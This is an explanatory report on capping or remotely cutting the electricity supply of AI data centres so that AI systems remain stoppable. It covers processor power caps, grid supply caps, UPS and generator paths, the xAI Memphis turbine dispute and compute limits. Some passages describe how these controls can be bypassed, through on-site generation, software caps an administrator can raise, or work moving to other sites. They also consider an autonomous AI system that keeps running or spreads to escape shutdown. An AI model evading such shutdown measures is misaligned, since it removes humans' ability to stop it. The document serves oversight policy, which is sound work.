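# Limiting and remotely cutting the electricity supply of AI systems

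## How electricity reaches an AI chip and where it can be limited or cut

Large AI systems run in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised processors and the equipment that powers and cools them. The processors can't compute without electricity, and two proposals for keeping AI stoppable rely on this. One would limit how much electricity an AI data centre may draw. The other would require its owner to install equipment that lets someone outside the building, such as a regulator or grid operator, cut the computers' power in an emergency. Neither proposal requires anyone to understand what the AI is doing, but the limit or cut must be applied at the right place in a long chain of transformers, breakers, batteries and generators. Engineers designed much of that chain to keep the computers running when something upstream fails.

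### Power, energy and the ways of reducing them

Power is the rate of electricity use, measured in watts, kilowatts (kW) or megawatts (MW, a million watts). Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws 100 MW for ten hours uses 1,000 megawatt-hours. A limit on power slows a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, but the run can still finish later. A limit on energy over a year caps the total computation that given hardware can do in that year, however fast it runs. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for power engineers, cites an estimate that training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took hundreds of megawatt-hours. A 1,000 MW site now uses that much in an hour or less.

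A power cap is a standing upper limit on how much power a processor, a rack or a site may draw. For example, an operator might set a 1,200-watt processor to use no more than 1,000 watts. A supply cap is a limit set by a utility, a grid operator or a law on how much power a site may take from the public grid. Curtailment is an order to use less power temporarily. For example, a grid operator might tell a 300 MW site to reduce its draw to 200 MW for three hours on a hot afternoon, and the site would keep running at the lower level.

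People easily confuse grid disconnection with power shutoff, and the confusion does harm. Grid disconnection separates the site from the public grid. The utility opens a breaker (a switch that can interrupt a large current) at the substation, the site's own supplies take over, and the computers keep running. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia moved roughly 3,000 MW to backup sources after a line fault, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. Power shutoff removes electricity from the computers, whatever its source. Someone opens the breakers that feed the racks, and the processors stop even though the grid and the generators are still working.

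### How much electricity is at stake

NVIDIA's GB200, a recent AI processor, has a power limit of up to 1.2 kW, about the draw of a small electric heater. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150 MW data centre where their employer, Meta, runs 83,000 GB200s. At full power, the processors alone would need about 100 MW.

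Operators mount the processors in racks, tall cabinets whose equipment shares a power supply. A rack of conventional servers uses 10 to 15 kW, according to Meier and colleagues. *800 VDC Architecture*, by Huntington and Tu of NVIDIA, gives the capacity of the company's AI rack power supplies as 145 kW for the first generation and 330 kW for the one that comes with its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. Actual use may be lower.

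The best public figures for whole sites come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW, a thousand MW) for computing hardware, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overhead. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 MW, followed by Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic at 1,037 MW and Oracle's Abilene site for OpenAI at 824 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The ranking of the top sites is unreliable. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranked Colossus 2 second at 946 MW, and the institute expects only about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should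 reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

All of these figures are capacities. Average use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so a supply cap set at the most a site can draw today would rarely reduce its use.

### The path from the grid to the chip

| Point on the path | Available limit | What a cut removes | Who holds the switch | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection and substation | Supply cap, curtailment | Grid power for the whole site | Utility or grid operator; site staff on their own side | Whatever batteries, generators and on-site plant can carry |
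| On-site power plant | Output, fuel | The site's own supply | Plant or site operator | Whatever the grid and batteries can carry |
| Transformers and main switchgear | Share of each hall or section | Grid power, and generator power if the generators join upstream | Site staff | Racks with batteries, for minutes; all other sections |
| UPS output | Rating of the unit | Battery power and everything upstream | Site staff | Racks with their own batteries or a second feed |
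| Rack feeds | Power of one rack | One rack, if every feed opens | Site staff, or a remote signal where the breaker accepts one | All other racks |
| Server power supply and processor | Power cap set in software | One server or chip | Whoever administers the servers | The rest of the site |

AI sites above about 100 MW should connect to the high-voltage transmission grid, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). An outsider has the most authority at that connection, but the least precise controls. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of nine grid operators in North America, Europe and Japan. Six already use connection terms or agreements that let them curtail large users' supply, and the other three are planning or discussing them. Operators want this power so that the grid can serve more load. One analysis cited in the paper found that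 the US grid could take 76 GW of new load if operators could count on curtailing 0.25 percent of annual peak demand.

Grid rules also limit how fast a site may change its draw. The operator in Alberta allows 10 MW per minute, and the Danish operator allows up to 60 MW. At Alberta's rate, a 1,000 MW site would need 100 minutes to come down to zero. An emergency order could presumably override such a rule, but Meier and colleagues warn that suddenly losing a load that large can push up the grid's frequency and make power stations trip. A supply cap also has to account for brief spikes. Malik, a journalist, quotes the founder of one equipment company as saying that a 1 GW site may use 1.5 GW for a split second. That spike would break a cap on instantaneous draw but not one on the hourly average, so the rule must specify which one applies.

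Some sites have their own power plants, which they run in normal operation as well as in emergencies. Regulators and grid operators increasingly encourage this. Since December 2025 the Irish grid operator, EirGrid, has required data centres of 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) or more to provide generation on site or nearby. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, plans to offer faster connections to data centres that bring their own generation. These rules protect other customers from shortages, but they also mean that more sites would keep computing if disconnected from the grid. At those sites, a shutoff has to act on the power plant, its fuel supply or the wiring between the plant and the chips.

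From the substation, transformers step the voltage down to around 11 to 15 kilovolts for distribution through the building, and then to around 400 to 480 volts for the racks. Switchgear, the cabinets that house the large breakers, connects the different power sources. In a Google design that Meier and colleagues describe, the backup generators connect at the medium-voltage stage, before the last transformer. At Meta's site, the supply then branches to sixty main switchboards rated at around 3 MW each, with three switchboards per hall and four halls in each of the five buildings. To shut down the whole site at that level, someone would have to open sixty breakers or send one command to all of them.

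The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) is a bank of batteries with converters on either side. In the most common design, incoming alternating current is converted to direct current and back again, with the battery permanently connected to the direct-current link. When the grid voltage falls too far, the input side shuts down and the battery automatically supplies the load without interruption. Meier and colleagues give typical battery runtimes of one to two minutes at the largest commercial sites, five minutes at cloud and shared facilities, and 10 to 15 minutes at those that serve financial customers, which gives the generators time to start. Once started, generators usually have to run for at least 20 to 30 minutes, and they can continue for as long as they have fuel.

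The effect of opening a breaker depends on where it sits relative to these supplies. Opening one upstream of the generators disconnects only the grid. Opening one between the generators and the UPS cuts off every long-lasting supply and leaves the computers with a few minutes of battery power. Opening one downstream of the UPS stops the computers immediately, unless their racks have their own batteries. The optional battery units in NVIDIA's new power racks, for example, deliver 80 kW for 60 seconds.

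Operators of AI training centres often leave the computers without an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), because the training software regularly saves checkpoints of its progress and the batteries would cost more than the work lost in an outage. At such a site, a cut upstream can stop the processors immediately, although generators, if the site has them, could restore their power.

In the last stretch, electricity passes through distribution units at the racks, which contain fuses and circuit breakers (*Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers*, 2026). NVIDIA's standard design feeds each rack through four cables but needs only three, so opening one breaker leaves the rack running. Its newer direct-current designs include shunt trips, coils that open a breaker when they receive a signal. They also include an electrically operated switch upstream of the rack that stays open, blocking power,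 until it receives a signal that the plug is locked in place. If the plug comes loose, the switch cuts power to the cable. The switch is fail-safe, meaning that a fault or lost signal leaves it in its safe state, here with the power off. Huntington and Tu describe it as protection for technicians. A remote shutoff could work on the same principle, letting power flow only while it receives a permission signal, but any loss of that signal would then shut down a site that was working properly.

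Inside the rack, power supply units convert the current to 54 volts DC, and regulators beside the chip lower the voltage to the 0.8 to 1.2 volts that *EasyRider* (2026) gives for the processor. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts the losses at 2 to 3 percent in distribution, 2 to 4 percent in the UPS, 4 to 6 percent in the rack supply and 8 to 12 percent in the regulators. At the midpoints of these ranges, about four-fifths of the electricity entering this chain reaches the chip.

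A processor's power cap is a software setting, and large operators already coordinate these caps across whole sites. Meta installs panels and racks whose combined ratings exceed that of the switchboard that feeds them. When any of this equipment nears its limit, Meta's control system lowers the cap on all the processors it supplies together, because the slowest chip holds back the rest in synchronised training. The same mechanism could apply a legal power limit to every chip, but it would offer little protection against an AI system or intruder with administrator rights over the servers.

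Cutting power to a site's cooling pumps would also stop its computers indirectly. The GB200 needs liquid cooling, and a site's computers have to shut down if its cooling fails. This method would depend on the servers' protective shutdown and risk damaging them.

### What survives a shutoff

A shutoff stops computation and wipes the processors' working memory, but the trained model's parameters, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, remain on disk. An interrupted training run loses only the work since its last checkpoint. Meier and colleagues report that the failure of a single machine halts an entire training job, which then reconfigures and restarts by itself, and that this can happen tens of times a day. The system can therefore resume as soon as power returns, so preventing a restart requires keeping the breaker open or taking control of the disks.

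An AI system that loses power at one site may also be able to run somewhere else. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider shutdown relatively straightforward technically while a system is confined to data centres. They doubt that shutdown is feasible once copies have spread to personal computers, and the options they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid. A cut at a single site can hold up a whole training run, because when several data centres train one model together and one of them trips, it signals the others to pause. A finished model that answers users from five sites would keep running at the other four if one lost power.

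### The case for acting through electricity

Supporters of a limit on electricity argue that the largest AI systems need large, visible electrical equipment that requires permits. A model's parameters can cross a border in minutes and chips fit in a lorry, but a site of several hundred megawatts needs land, a substation, transformers and a grid operator's consent. Song and colleagues estimate that building a data centre takes 18 to 36 months and that the grid side of the process takes 5 to 10 years. A government that set the limit at the connection stage could act before anything dangerous ran at the site, and it would not have to judge any particular model. Epoch's work supports the claim about visibility, since the institute located its sites without any legal power of inspection. But Epoch also says that sites below 100 MW are harder to find. A fixed number of megawatts also supports more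 computation each time chips improve. Ardestani and colleagues report that the GB200 has twice the performance per watt of the older H100.

A mandatory remote shutoff would use the same electrical equipment to address a different worry, loss of control, in which human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous AI system. The software people would normally use to stop the system may have failed, but an open breaker stops the current whatever the software does. Supporters say a government could install and test the equipment in advance because the largest systems occupy a limited number of big sites. Lawmakers in Britain and the United States proposed versions of the idea in 2026. Many data centres already have emergency power-off buttons for fires and electrical accidents, but those generally need a person in the building who is willing to press one. The objections to a remote shutoff are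 that a sudden cut can disturb the grid, that it would also stop other customers' work, since one site may run many unrelated jobs, and that an attacker might be able to operate the switch.

The case for limiting or cutting power seems strongest for training the most capable models, which ties up a lot of hardware in known places for weeks or months, and weaker for a finished model that fits on a few racks. How well either measure would work in practice depends on equipment and procedure, and most of the evidence comes from places that had nothing to do with AI, including a nuclear reactor and a regional power company. Three questions apply to each of these cases: whether the cut reaches the computers or whatever else it was meant to stop, whether it works when needed, and who can command it.

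## Limiting the power of processors: what the experiments measured

Operators of supercomputers and data centres already cap the power of their processors, mostly to save energy or to fit more chips into a building. Their measurements show that a modest cut in power reduces computation only a little, and for some kinds of work almost not at all.

### How a processor stays under its cap

An AI processor has sensors that measure its power draw. When the draw reaches the cap, the control software lowers the clock frequency, which is the number of steps the circuits take per second, and the voltage falls with it. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the power circuits use in switching is proportional to the clock frequency multiplied by the square of the voltage. If both fall by 10 percent, switching power falls by 27 percent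 (0.9 × 0.9² is about 0.73), but the arithmetic slows by only 10 percent. This is why removing the first watts reduced speed so little.

Deeper power cuts slow the processor more for each watt saved. Once the voltage reaches the lowest level at which the circuits work reliably, power falls no faster than the clock speed. The memory also keeps drawing power whatever the clock speed. When Ma and colleagues slowed the clock of one processor to a fifth of its top setting, its total draw fell by only about a third. *FROST* (2023), a study of image-recognition models, found that caps below 30 to 40 percent of full power can sharply increase running time and, as a result, energy use.

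A power cap on NVIDIA's H200, which is rated at 700 watts, lowers the clock speed of the computing cores but leaves that of the memory almost unchanged. Jobs that spend much of their time waiting for data from memory therefore lose less speed than jobs that keep the cores busy.

### The early results from MIT

McDonald, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Great Power, Great Responsibility*, tested power caps at MIT Lincoln Laboratory on NVIDIA V100 processors, which had a default limit of 250 W. They trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on clusters of 2 to more than 400 processors. Averaged over those clusters, a 150 W cap reduced energy use by 13.7 percent and lengthened training by 6.8 percent. A 200 W cap barely changed the training time, while a 100 W cap made it 31.4 percent longer. The laboratory later used caps routinely. In MIT Sloan's *What is power capping?*, Vijay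 Gadepally, a senior staff member there, gives the laboratory's limits as 150 or 250 W depending on the processor, or about 60 to 80 percent of full power.

The caps did not make the trained models worse. McDonald and colleagues point out that two runs with the same starting values, data and number of steps produce identical parameters under different caps, and capping only makes a run finish later.

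A cap across a whole computing centre had a smaller effect. Zhao, Samsi and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI*, analysed 123,204 jobs on MIT's SuperCloud system, 19,676 of which ran under a cap of 60 percent. By matching capped jobs with similar uncapped ones, they estimated that the cap reduced average draw by less than 5 W per processor. This is probably because the average job drew only about 70 W, so most jobs would rarely have reached the cap. They warn that users who notice a slowdown may ask for more processors, which would cancel the saving.

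### Measurements on current processors

The largest set of training measurements comes from Emerald AI, a company that sells software for adjusting data centres' power use. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) carried out 131 half-hour runs with four open language models on 8 to 32 H200s, at power caps from 200 to 700 W. For each job, they divided the percentage cut in power by the percentage loss of speed and averaged the result over the caps. A ratio of 1 would mean that speed fell in proportion to power. The jobs' averages were all above 1, ranging from 1.10 to 2.67.

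The ratio depended on the type of model. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word), had a median ratio of 1.27. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, had a median of 2.10 when the team fine-tuned them (trained finished models further). If those ratios held at every cap, a 30 percent cut in power would slow the dense models by about 24 percent and the fine-tuning of mixture-of-experts models by about 14 percent. An operator ordered to save power can make the deepest cuts to the jobs that slow down least, so the site loses less computation than if every job were cut equally.

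Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, tested H100s and H200s, sixteen processors at a time. On large matrix multiplications, raising the cap from 200 to 400 W brought the biggest gains, and each extra 100 W above 500 W added only about 10 percent. The cap failed on a memory-heavy test, where an H200 limited to 200 W drew about 250 W because its cores were already at their lowest clock and the memory needed too much of the remaining power. A legal limit on each chip would have to allow for this, or inspectors would have to measure the power drawn instead of relying on the chip's own setting.

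For NVIDIA's larger GB200, Ardestani and colleagues simulated training to plan Meta's 150 MW data centre. They projected that lowering the cap from 1,200 to 1,000 W would reduce a processor's speed by 5 percent, and that lowering it to 900 W would reduce it by 12 percent. Meta wanted the lower cap so that it could install more processors. It estimated that the site could support 74,000 GB200s at 1,200 W or 86,000 at 960 W, and that the larger number would do about 11 percent more work in total. A rule that capped the power of each processor but not the number of processors could therefore increase the total computation at a site with a fixed electricity supply.

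Some jobs use much less power than the cap allows. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) measured NVIDIA's B200 and B300, rated at 1,000 and 1,100 W, in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* while the chips ran image models without a reduced cap. One model used 95 to 97 percent of the rated power on both chips, and another used only 36 percent on the B300. A cap at half the rating would have slowed the first model considerably but not the second. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) compared NVIDIA and AMD processors on several applications and found that no single power limit was the most efficient for every application.

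### The Phoenix field trial

In May 2025, Emerald AI tested whether a working cluster could reduce its power when the local grid was under strain. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which used 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Two local utilities required the cluster to stay 25 percent below its average power for three hours during peak demand, and to make each change over 15 minutes to avoid disturbing the grid.

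The team sorted the jobs by how much delay their users would accept. Some could not be slowed at all, and others could lose up to 10, 25 or 50 percent of their average speed over three to six hours. Emerald's software then reduced power by lowering processors' power caps, pausing jobs, or moving jobs onto fewer processors. It used pauses and reallocation without any caps on 1 May, and caps with pauses on 3 May, and met the utilities' terms both times. The team also re-enacted a Californian grid emergency from August 2020, in which the cluster cut its power by 15 percent and then by another 10. Over 33 experiments with 212 jobs, the software achieved every required reduction, and no job slowed by more than its user had allowed.

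This is good evidence that a willing operator can curtail an AI cluster's power use accurately and without new hardware. But the cluster was small, with processors that could draw only about 0.1 MW in total at 400 W each. Most of the researchers worked for the company whose software they were testing. They had profiled every job in advance, and they measured the power used by the processors rather than by the whole building. The software also left real-time services, such as models answering users, at full speed.

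The operator cooperated throughout, which a regulator could not count on in an emergency. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), a follow-up by Emerald AI, NVIDIA, Oracle and two power-industry partners, demonstrated software that shifts work between distant clusters according to the strain on each local grid. This helps the grid, but it would also let an AI system's computation continue elsewhere if someone were trying to restrain it.

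### From megawatts to computation

The training speed possible under a supply cap is the site's power divided by the power needed per processor, multiplied by the operations each processor actually performs per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the H100 at 700 W and about 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. Cooling, networking and the rest of the server about double the power, to 1,400 W per processor. Meta's planning figures of 108,000 H100s at a 150 MW site give almost the same power per processor.

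A 100 MW site could therefore run about 71,000 of these processors. Training software never uses their full capacity. If they achieved 40 percent of their peak speed, together they would perform 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 200 days.

The GB200 shortens this considerably. At Meta's cap of 960 W, the site needs about 1,740 W per GB200, including its share of the power used by everything else in the building, and Meta's planners expected each GB200 to do 2.4 times the work of an H100. The table shows the same calculation for both processors and for a hypothetical chip that performs twice as many operations per joule as the GB200.

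| Processor at a 100 MW site | Operations per second | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 203 days | 405 days |
| GB200 capped at 960 W | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 105 days | 210 days |
| Hypothetical chip, twice as efficient as the GB200 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 53 days | 105 days |

Training time equals the number of operations needed divided by the product of the site's power and its operations per joule. Doubling the operations per joule halves the time, so a government would have to halve the supply cap to keep the delay constant. Efficiency doesn't always improve that much between processor generations. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) found that the B200 processed 1.32 times as many tokens per joule as the H200 when training a small language model. With a gain of that size, the 200-day run would still take about 150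 days.

Capping the processors' power at an existing site also delays training less than one would expect from the size of the cut. If the H100 site trained a dense model with its processors' power cut by 30 percent, and the ratio from Emerald's H200 tests held, the run would take about 265 days instead of about 200 and would still produce the same model.

### Running a trained model

Power limits have even less effect on most uses of a finished model. Ma and colleagues tested models with about four billion parameters on a single H200. A model generates text one token at a time, and the processor has to load the model's parameters from memory for each token. The cores are often idle during loading, so the chip drew only 147 to 292 W, and setting the cap anywhere between 280 and 700 W changed the speed by less than 3 percent. The exception was a large batch of long answers generated together,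 where a 280 W cap cut the speed by up to 44 percent. A strict cap might therefore noticeably slow a busy commercial service, but probably not a single copy of a model working on a task.

A cap on the whole site's supply would hardly affect that copy either. Zand and colleagues ran Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on eight B200 processors and generated about 11,000 tokens a second. The processors are rated at 8 kW in total. Even allowing for cooling and other equipment, a 100 MW site could run thousands of copies like this. The largest current models need more hardware per copy, but a cap low enough to stop one copy would also stop almost everything else at the site.

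### Capping computation instead

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes to limit computation itself. Governments would set a hard limit of 10²⁷ operations on the total computation that goes into any AI model's output, and another of 10²⁰ operations per second on the rate at which a system runs. Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ per second. Aguirre wants China and the United States to agree on the limits, and he argues that checking compliance would involve only a handful of companies because so few make the necessary chips.

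Aguirre's limit on total computation would prohibit training runs that a supply cap would only delay. A 100 MW site full of GB200s would reach 10²⁷ operations in about 210 days. The developer could continue past that point under a supply cap, but would have to end the run under Aguirre's rule, and more efficient chips would only reach the limit sooner. His second limit applies to finished models, which supply caps barely affect, but it is high enough that a single system would need about 180 MW of GB200s at 40 percent use to reach it.

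The main difficulty is counting operations. An outsider can measure a site's electricity at the grid connection, but only the operator knows the number of operations unless the chips report it. Aguirre would start with good-faith estimates and move to cryptographic proof, backed by chips that need a renewed licence after a set amount of computation. The rules would also have to define an operation, since manufacturers' advertised speeds often assume a shortcut that roughly doubles the figure. Electricity records could help, because an inspector who knew which chips a site had and how much energy they had used could calculate the most computation they could have done.

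Aguirre concedes that his caps would become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper and more efficient, because smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually single processors, could reach them. Better algorithms might also require a lower limit, or make the amount of computation a poor guide to danger. His proposal seems better suited than a supply cap to stopping a particular training run, but it depends on much more cooperation from chipmakers and developers.

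Power caps on processors are software settings, so an operator can easily undo them. In Phoenix, Emerald's software set the caps by running a standard NVIDIA command on each machine, and the same command can raise them. Meta raised its cap from 960 to 1,020 W after measuring how much power its racks used, and gained 2 to 3 percent in speed. A government that did not trust the operator would have to limit the electricity before it reached the servers, or require chips that do not run without permission.

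## Limiting a site's grid supply: xAI's data centre in Memphis

An operator can't undo a limit at the grid connection with a software command, because the utility controls its own side of that connection. But the operator can bring in its own power plant, as xAI did in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, and it now operates as SpaceXAI. The Memphis grid couldn't deliver as much electricity as xAI wanted by the time xAI wanted it. Nobody intended this shortfall to restrain AI, but it left the company in much the same position as a supply cap would have.

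### Colossus: 8 MW from the grid, then gas

xAI opened its first Memphis data centre, Colossus, in July 2024 with a grid supply of 8 MW. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), raised this to 50 MW over the summer by upgrading a substation, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites an estimate that the site's 100,000 processors needed 155 MW. At that rate, 8 MW would run about 5,000 processors and 50 MW about 32,000. xAI made up the difference with portable gas turbines. By August they were burning gas from a main that xAI had built, and they had no air permit, as the Daily Memphian reported in *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024).

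A larger grid supply needed the consent of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned company that supplies Memphis with power. Its board approved 150 MW on 7 November 2024, which E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power ‘world’s largest supercomputer’* described as the last major regulatory hurdle. Fortune (2025) reported in January that MLGW still had to build a new substation, at xAI's expense, before it could deliver the power, and that it was reviewing a request for another 150 MW.

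Meanwhile, the number of turbines at Colossus grew. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents their opponents, counted up to 35, with a combined capacity of 421 MW, nearly three times the grid supply that the TVA had approved. On 2 July 2025 the county gave xAI permits for 15 (De Chant, *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*, 2025). The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, described these 15 as secondary emergency backup. xAI said in a statement carried by WREG, a local broadcaster, that the turbines' emissions controls would make the plant the cleanest of its kind in the country. In May the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had demanded an emergency shutdown because of the pollution. MLGW replied that it had no authority over turbine permits and had to serve any customer in its territory, according to the Tri-State Defender.

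The utility could therefore have cut off Colossus's grid power but not its other supply. Court papers from a later case rate this model of turbine at 13 MW, so the 15 permitted units could produce 195 MW, enough to run the original 100,000 processors without grid power.

### Colossus 2: a power plant across the state line

xAI hardly waited for grid power at its second Memphis site, Colossus 2. In July 2025 MLGW said it was supplying about 0.5 MW to xAI's address there and nothing to the supercomputer, according to 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven*. xAI put natural gas turbines in Southaven, just across the border in Mississippi, and sends the electricity to Tennessee.

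The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit over the plant, uses emails between xAI's consultants and the Mississippi regulator to trace the build-up of turbines. The first three were on site on 1 August 2025. By September the plan was for 18, with an output of 400.5 MW, and by 18 December xAI was due to have 27, with at least 495 MW. xAI acknowledged 27 in January 2026. Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) reports that regulators' emails in July listed 59, none with a federal air permit. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* gives the regulators' count that month as 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW. This capacity is well above Epoch AI's estimate of 1,246 MW for the data centre itself.

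xAI also added batteries. SpaceX's prospectus describes a gigawatt-scale installation of Tesla batteries, deployed in 2026 alongside gas turbines, according to *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*. Batteries can carry a site above a power limit for a few hours, but they have to recharge, so they can't raise its average consumption. Turbines can, and xAI plans to buy more of them. The Next Web reports that the filing discloses another $2.8 billion of turbine purchases.

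The shortage of grid power therefore did little to limit computation at either site. It may have delayed xAI by some weeks and cost it a lot of money, but capping the grid supply at 8, 50 or 150 MW would not have limited Colossus to the number of processors that such a supply can run.

### The dispute over permits

xAI's position, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarises it, is that turbines mounted on trailers are temporary mobile units and need no permit as stationary sources of pollution. Mississippi's regulator had agreed in July 2025, and let portable turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. The NAACP points out that federal rules count a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even when it sits on a vehicle. It adds that xAI laid concrete pads under the turbines and installed at least ten transformers between them. In May 2026 it asked the court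 to stop the plant until xAI had permits and better pollution controls.

The US Department of Justice sided with xAI, objecting in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that the lawsuit threatened the power supply of an AI system that the military uses. A Pentagon official declared that Grok was one of only four proprietary models suitable for national security work, and that it had helped US forces attack 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Mississippi's governor warned of damage to the state's economy.

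The court rejected the government's motion in October 2026. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also denied xAI's request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She had not yet decided whether to stop the turbines while the case continued.

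The case is about air pollution, so the judge will not rule on whether Grok is dangerous. But if a regulator wanted to cut the plant's output for safety reasons, any part of government that depended on the model would probably raise the same objection.

### How a utility enforces a supply cap

A site's supply cap is first set in the connection agreement, a contract in which the utility promises to deliver up to a stated number of megawatts and the customer promises not to take more. The utility sizes its lines and transformers to match, so the equipment also roughly limits how much power the site can draw. Meters at the site boundary record how much the customer takes, usually as an average over 15 or 30 minutes, so the utility can detect a breach afterwards.

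To stop a breach as it happens, the utility needs a protective relay, a device that measures current and voltage and opens a breaker when they pass a set threshold. Engineers usually set these relays to protect equipment from faults, at levels well above the normal load. To enforce the 150 MW cap, the utility would have to add a setting that opens the breaker when the site exceeds the cap for, say, five minutes, so that a brief spike doesn't disconnect it. Opening the breaker cuts the site's whole grid supply, not just the excess, so a utility would probably send a warning first.

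Customers who exceed the limit or ignore an order can face penalties. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, recommends charges based on a site's highest demand in each billing period, and fines for sites that fail to reduce their load when told to.

None of these measures limits the power a site generates for itself. For example, a site with a 150 MW cap on grid supply and its own 400 MW gas plant can supply its computers with 550 MW while the meter at its boundary reads 150 MW. The relay does not trip, the site has kept to its agreement, and it owes no penalty.

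### Capping the total instead

A cap on a site's total power would have to count what the site takes from the grid, plus what its generators produce and its batteries discharge, minus what it puts into the batteries or sends back to the grid. An inspector could measure this with sealed meters on each generator and battery or, more simply, with meters on the feeds to the computers. Either method needs access to the site, but the Memphis records show how much an outsider can establish without it.

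Air permits list the number and type of turbines, and a large plant is hard to run legally without a permit. Federal law requires a construction permit for plants that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines at Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 3.4 tons per megawatt, so about 73 MW of these turbines would reach the threshold. A plant with better pollution controls could produce far more electricity for the same emissions, so although emissions are a good sign that a site has turbines, they are a poor measure of how much electricity the turbines produce.

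Fuel use is a better measure. Turbines of this kind convert a little over a third of the energy in their gas into electricity, so a 495 MW plant at full output burns about 1,400 MW of gas. A pipeline company's meter would show that, and closing the company's valve would be another way to cut the site's power. Neither would cover fuel that the operator had stored on site.

An aircraft crew photographed the Southaven plant with a thermal camera on 31 October 2025 and found at least nine of its 18 turbines hot, which indicates they were running. Five were 13 MW turbines and four were larger ones of 22 to 25 MW. At full output those nine would produce between 153 and 165 MW, but the imagery doesn't show how much power each one was producing. It also covers only one moment, and by the following July the plant had about four times as many turbines.

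Fines for exceeding a power cap would need to be much larger than those for air pollution. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 per day of violation, or $45 million a year if the court counts one violation a day. Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 495 MW would bring in $5 billion or more a year, and the fine would be less than 1 percent of that. To make a breach unprofitable, the penalty for exceeding a cap would have to be at least roughly $1,100 to $1,400 per excess megawatt-hour.

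### Supply limits adopted for other reasons

Governments and grid operators already limit data centres' electricity to protect other customers. Some limits apply to a single site, others to a region or to annual consumption, and hardly any cover electricity that a site generates itself.

| Measure | What it limits | A site with its own generation |
|---|---|---|
| Texas pause on data-centre grid approvals, August 2026 | New connections across a region | Exempt |
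| Irish connection policy, since December 2025 | Access to the grid for each new site of about 10 MW or more, with no ceiling on what the site uses | Meets the condition |
| Right to interrupt supply in emergencies (AI Now Institute) | Each site's grid supply, for hours or days | Can keep running |
| Annual cap on sales to data centres (AI Now Institute) | A year's grid electricity from one supplier | Falls outside the cap |

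The pause in Texas, which also has a law on remote disconnection, gives developers a reason to copy Colossus 2, because a site that supplies its own power can go ahead while others wait. Ireland goes further and requires data centres to provide their own generation.

The AI Now Institute wants cities and utilities to keep the right to interrupt a data centre's supply when households need the power, such as during a heatwave. It cites a proposal by state legislators that would let the grid operator PJM do this at times of peak demand. Such interruptions are usually too short to reduce a site's computation much. Québec's public utility can order cryptocurrency miners, on two hours' notice, to cut their power demand to 5 percent of its recent peak, but for at most 300 hours a year. An AI site interrupted for that long would lose about 3 percent of its annual computation.

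An annual cap is more restrictive, although the operator can choose when to use its allowance. A site allowed an average of 100 MW over the year could draw 300 MW for four months, finish a training run and then shut down until January. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Maine, which it says caps data centres' share of a power provider's in-state sales at 25 percent. That cap applies to data centres as a group, so one large site could still use most of the allowance.

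### Whether conditions on grid connection would slow AI

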